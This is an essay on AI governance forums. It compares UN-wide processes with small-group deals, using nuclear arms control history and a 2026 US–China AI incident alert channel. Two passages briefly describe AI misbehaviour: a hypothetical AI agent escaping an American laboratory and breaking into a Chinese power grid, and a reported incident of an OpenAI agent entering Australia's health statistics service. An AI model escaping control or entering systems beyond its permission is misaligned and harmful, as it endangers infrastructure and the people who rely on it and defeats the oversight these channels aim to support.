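António Guterres is the best-known advocate of universal forums for AI. The main argument for them is that rules agreed by a few states leave gaps. If ten countries license frontier AI and an eleventh does not, a developer has a reason to move to the eleventh. Gaps matter most for problems such as pandemics, where everyone's safety depends on the state with the weakest precautions. States are also more likely to respect rules that they helped to write.

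In a 2009 essay on "minilateralism", the writer Moisés Naím proposed inviting the smallest number of countries that could have the largest effect on a problem. For climate change he suggested about 20, since the 20 largest polluters produced roughly three-quarters of emissions. Twenty governments have 190 bilateral relationships to manage, compared with 18,528 for 193 governments. A small group can also start work while other countries are undecided and admit them later. But the countries most willing to join may not be the ones causing the danger.

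In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls for the United States and Russia to return to sustained talks on a new nuclear framework agreement. Only the states that own the warheads can dismantle them, and two rivals may let each other's inspectors see things they would never show to 191 other governments. Kimball doesn't think talks between two powers are enough, and he also wants China, France and Britain to join the United States and Russia in freezing the size of their nuclear forces.

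### Reykjavik and the missile treaty

In October 1986 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met for two days in Reykjavik and discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons within ten years. Gorbachev insisted that the United States limit testing of its planned space-based missile defence to the laboratory during those ten years. Reagan refused, and they left without an agreement.

Negotiators kept much of what the meeting had produced, although it had looked like a failure. Officials had worked through the night on a plan to cut each side's long-range forces to 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers. The leaders had also agreed to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe, with each side keeping 100 such warheads elsewhere. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that a deal on missile defence come first. That December he and Reagan signed a treaty banning all their ground-launched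 missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each side's inspectors had monitored the other. The START treaty of 1991 used the same limits of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 delivery vehicles. Gorbachev wanted to reduce military spending anyway, so some cuts might have come without Reykjavik. But the INF treaty was signed only 14 months after the failed summit, and a conference of all states would probably have taken much longer.

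The talks also alarmed America's allies. Reagan had offered to eliminate all ballistic missiles while Britain was planning to buy American ones for its own deterrent, and Margaret Thatcher flew to see him within weeks. Japan objected that the Soviet Union would keep its remaining warheads in Asia. The final treaty removed those too, so an ally's complaint could still affect the outcome after the leaders had met.

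The treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, could build as many of these missiles as it liked, an example of how a third power can make a two-power treaty harder to keep.

### US–Russian arms control since New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Kimball writes that Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the main limits while they negotiated a new agreement. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. If that deal existed, it would have run out in August.

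In late September the Kremlin said that arms control talks with the United States should have begun "yesterday" (*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). They had not begun by December. The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, wants a "new era" of arms control that includes China. But China has little reason to accept limits, because it has just over 600 warheads (Brandon Sun, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026). A common ceiling at the American or Russian level would let China's arsenal grow about eightfold, and one at China's level would require the other two countries to give up almost nine-tenths of theirs.

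Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They repeated that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Putin acknowledged that their declaration set no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Kimball called it useful but "woefully insufficient". The five recognised nuclear powers have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without agreeing on any cuts, and in their joint statement of 2022 they said more about disarmament than the three leaders did in Shenzhen.

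### American and Chinese positions on AI

The United States and China disagree about who should govern AI. At the Security Council in September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation). At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global rules that could constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

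The American position allows narrow agreements. Its supporters can argue that most UN members have no frontier AI company and so would lose little from rules that might slow American developers. They can also argue that a rival could sign such rules and secretly break them. But by the same reasoning, the leading country would decide how much risk everyone else must accept.

China wants the UN to be the main channel. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, repeated this on 28 September and said that China was also willing to talk to the United States. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. A reporter described the organisation as recently founded and asked Guo whether China was now moving towards the narrower American approach of safety talks and alerts between selected parties, but Guo did not accept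 that China had to choose between the two.

UN-centred governance suits China's interests too. Developing countries form a large majority in the General Assembly, and many of them share China's emphasis on access to AI. A new organisation in Shanghai would give China some of the influence that summit hosts enjoy. China also criticises selective groups. When a reporter asked in November about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, Mao Ning, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, replied that countries should not form closed "small circles" in AI. China nevertheless holds a two-country dialogue with the United States, although that dialogue is not directed against anyone.

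The Center on International Cooperation identified three scales of AI governance at the General Assembly in September: like-minded coalitions, the US–China deal and the UN's universal processes. One coalition of 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, called for AI to stay under human control. Such a group can state a principle quickly and clearly. But neither Finland nor Norway hosts a leading developer, so they depend on other governments to apply the principle to the companies that do the most advanced work.

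### The Trump–Xi agreement of September 2026

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials during trade talks in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. The proposal excluded American controls on chip exports, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Those controls are one of the most contentious subjects between the two countries. China's Commerce Ministry said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during the talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). It was the first within the trade talks, but American and Chinese officials had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden.

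Trump and Xi then met in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes what each government published on 25 and 26 September. They agreed on two things:

- a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by or in November;
- a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents.

The two governments used different names for the subject. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and said that both sides had agreed to the term. The Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference could matter later if one side argued that a less capable system was not "super intelligence" and so fell outside the agreement.

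China and the United States also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that such working-level contacts could make the relationship more stable than personal diplomacy alone could.

Bessent gave the fullest public explanation in a speech on 10 November. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into the computers that control a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials could mistake this for a deliberate attack. A quick warning from Washington, with technical details they could check, might prevent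 retaliation.

### What the channel still lacks

Neither government has said publicly which incidents it must report, who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Journalists have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, but the United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed on much more than that.

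| | US–Soviet nuclear arrangements | US–China AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| Direct line | Hotline, 1963 | Agreed in September 2026 |
| What each side must report | Unexplained incidents that might involve a nuclear explosion and start a war (1971) | Undefined |
| How fast | Immediately (1971) | Promptly, with no stated limit |
| Who receives the message | Permanently staffed centres (agreed in 1987) | Undefined |
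| What the reporting side must do | Try to make the weapon harmless (1971) | Undefined |

The Cold War arrangements took 24 years to develop, so it would be unfair to expect complete arrangements for AI within weeks, but AI is changing much faster than nuclear weapons did. Without a definition of a serious incident, a government can stay silent and claim that an incident was not serious enough to report. The political scientist Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, also warns that the two countries have no common understanding of how to respond, so one could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

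A hotline between governments works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A hotline also depends on national rules that make developers report incidents quickly, because a government can pass on only what it knows.

The Chinese side seems to have understood these gaps. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited someone involved in the negotiations who said that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The post, which Wallstreetcn republished as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed three possible subjects: how to define a major risk and a serious loss of control; what the governments should report, how quickly, and what would follow if one of them failed to do so; and how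 more countries could be heard.

### What the November meetings added

On 8 October a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry's spokesperson referred the question to another department. By 17 November the governments had not announced a separate date, and by early December neither appears to have reported a separate session. Officials may have discussed AI in Shenzhen instead, since Bessent had said the leaders' meeting there would advance the dialogue.

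Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, before the three-way meeting with Putin. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He first said the agreement covered "any military decisions", but at another point mentioned only "major" actions and operations. A drone that picks its own target might break the broader promise but not the narrower one.

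The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not confirm the promise. It reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement or the incident channel. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi made a narrower promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments announced it. The Shenzhen promise is weaker evidence of agreement than the Lima promise until China confirms it.

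The leaders' meetings therefore produced a possible new principle but no public answer on triggers, staff or response times. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AI will compete with trade for their attention, because the tariff truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told EconoTimes that cooperation could start with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. A shared definition of an incident would fit that description.

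### Whether the forums compete

States can easily reuse wording from one forum in another. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, traces the Shenzhen declaration's line on nuclear war to Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985. The line also appears in the Pact for the Future, and it is easy to repeat because it does not require anyone to give up a weapon.

Deals between a few states have sometimes led to stronger universal ones. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Other states then made the treaty fairer by winning changes, including the article that commits the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. In 2014 the United States and China announced climate targets together. Their statement included a phrase about countries' different circumstances that helped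 settle the Paris Agreement a year later.

The Copenhagen climate conference of 2009 shows how negotiating in a small group can go wrong. The United States, Brazil, China, India and South Africa settled the main points in a small meeting, then presented the result to the full conference. The other states had only hours to accept it, compared with the months they had to change the draft in 1967. Several countries, including Bolivia, Sudan, Tuvalu and Venezuela, objected that they had been shut out, and the conference "took note" of the text instead of adopting it.

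For AI, the most useful connection would be a shared definition of a serious incident. Yoshua Bengio asked the Security Council for one, and the United States and China need one for their channel. If the two governments agreed on one, they could submit it to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027, where other countries could propose changes. The UN's scientific panel could also give both governments a starting draft that neither had written.

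The forums could still undermine each other. An American official could cite the channel as proof that the UN is unnecessary, and China could use its support for the UN to avoid making specific promises to Washington. Countries may also feel pressure to choose between an American supply-chain group and a Chinese-led organisation. The September 2026 agreement does not prevent any of this, because it contains nothing about how other countries might use or join the channel.

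### What smaller states lose

Smaller states can miss warnings that concern them. A channel between the United States and China would not have alerted Australia when an OpenAI agent entered its health statistics service in June 2026. Countries without a frontier AI company may be just as exposed to such incidents, and many have fewer experts to detect them.

Excluded states also lose influence over what the powerful discuss. The Shenzhen declaration did not mention the war in Ukraine, and neither Ukraine nor allies of the United States such as Germany, Japan and South Korea had a seat at the meeting. The three leaders did declare that state officials should have immunity from international courts, one of which, the International Criminal Court, has a warrant out for Putin. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told Reuters that the big powers dictate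 and the small powers suffer.

Smaller states can benefit from talks that exclude them. Europeans did not negotiate the 1987 missile treaty, but it removed missiles that would have struck their cities. A reliable communication channel that prevented a war between the United States and China would benefit almost everyone. Exclusion is more dangerous for smaller states when the two powers decide how to divide costs or agree to tolerate a risk that falls mainly on others.

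Some smaller states can insist on being consulted because the great powers need something from them. The 1987 treaty required inspections at American bases in Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany, so those five governments had to consent. In AI, the Dutch company ASML sells the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea produce most of those chips. Even the two leading AI powers do not fully control the source of the risk, and the governments that share control could ask for the same alerts.
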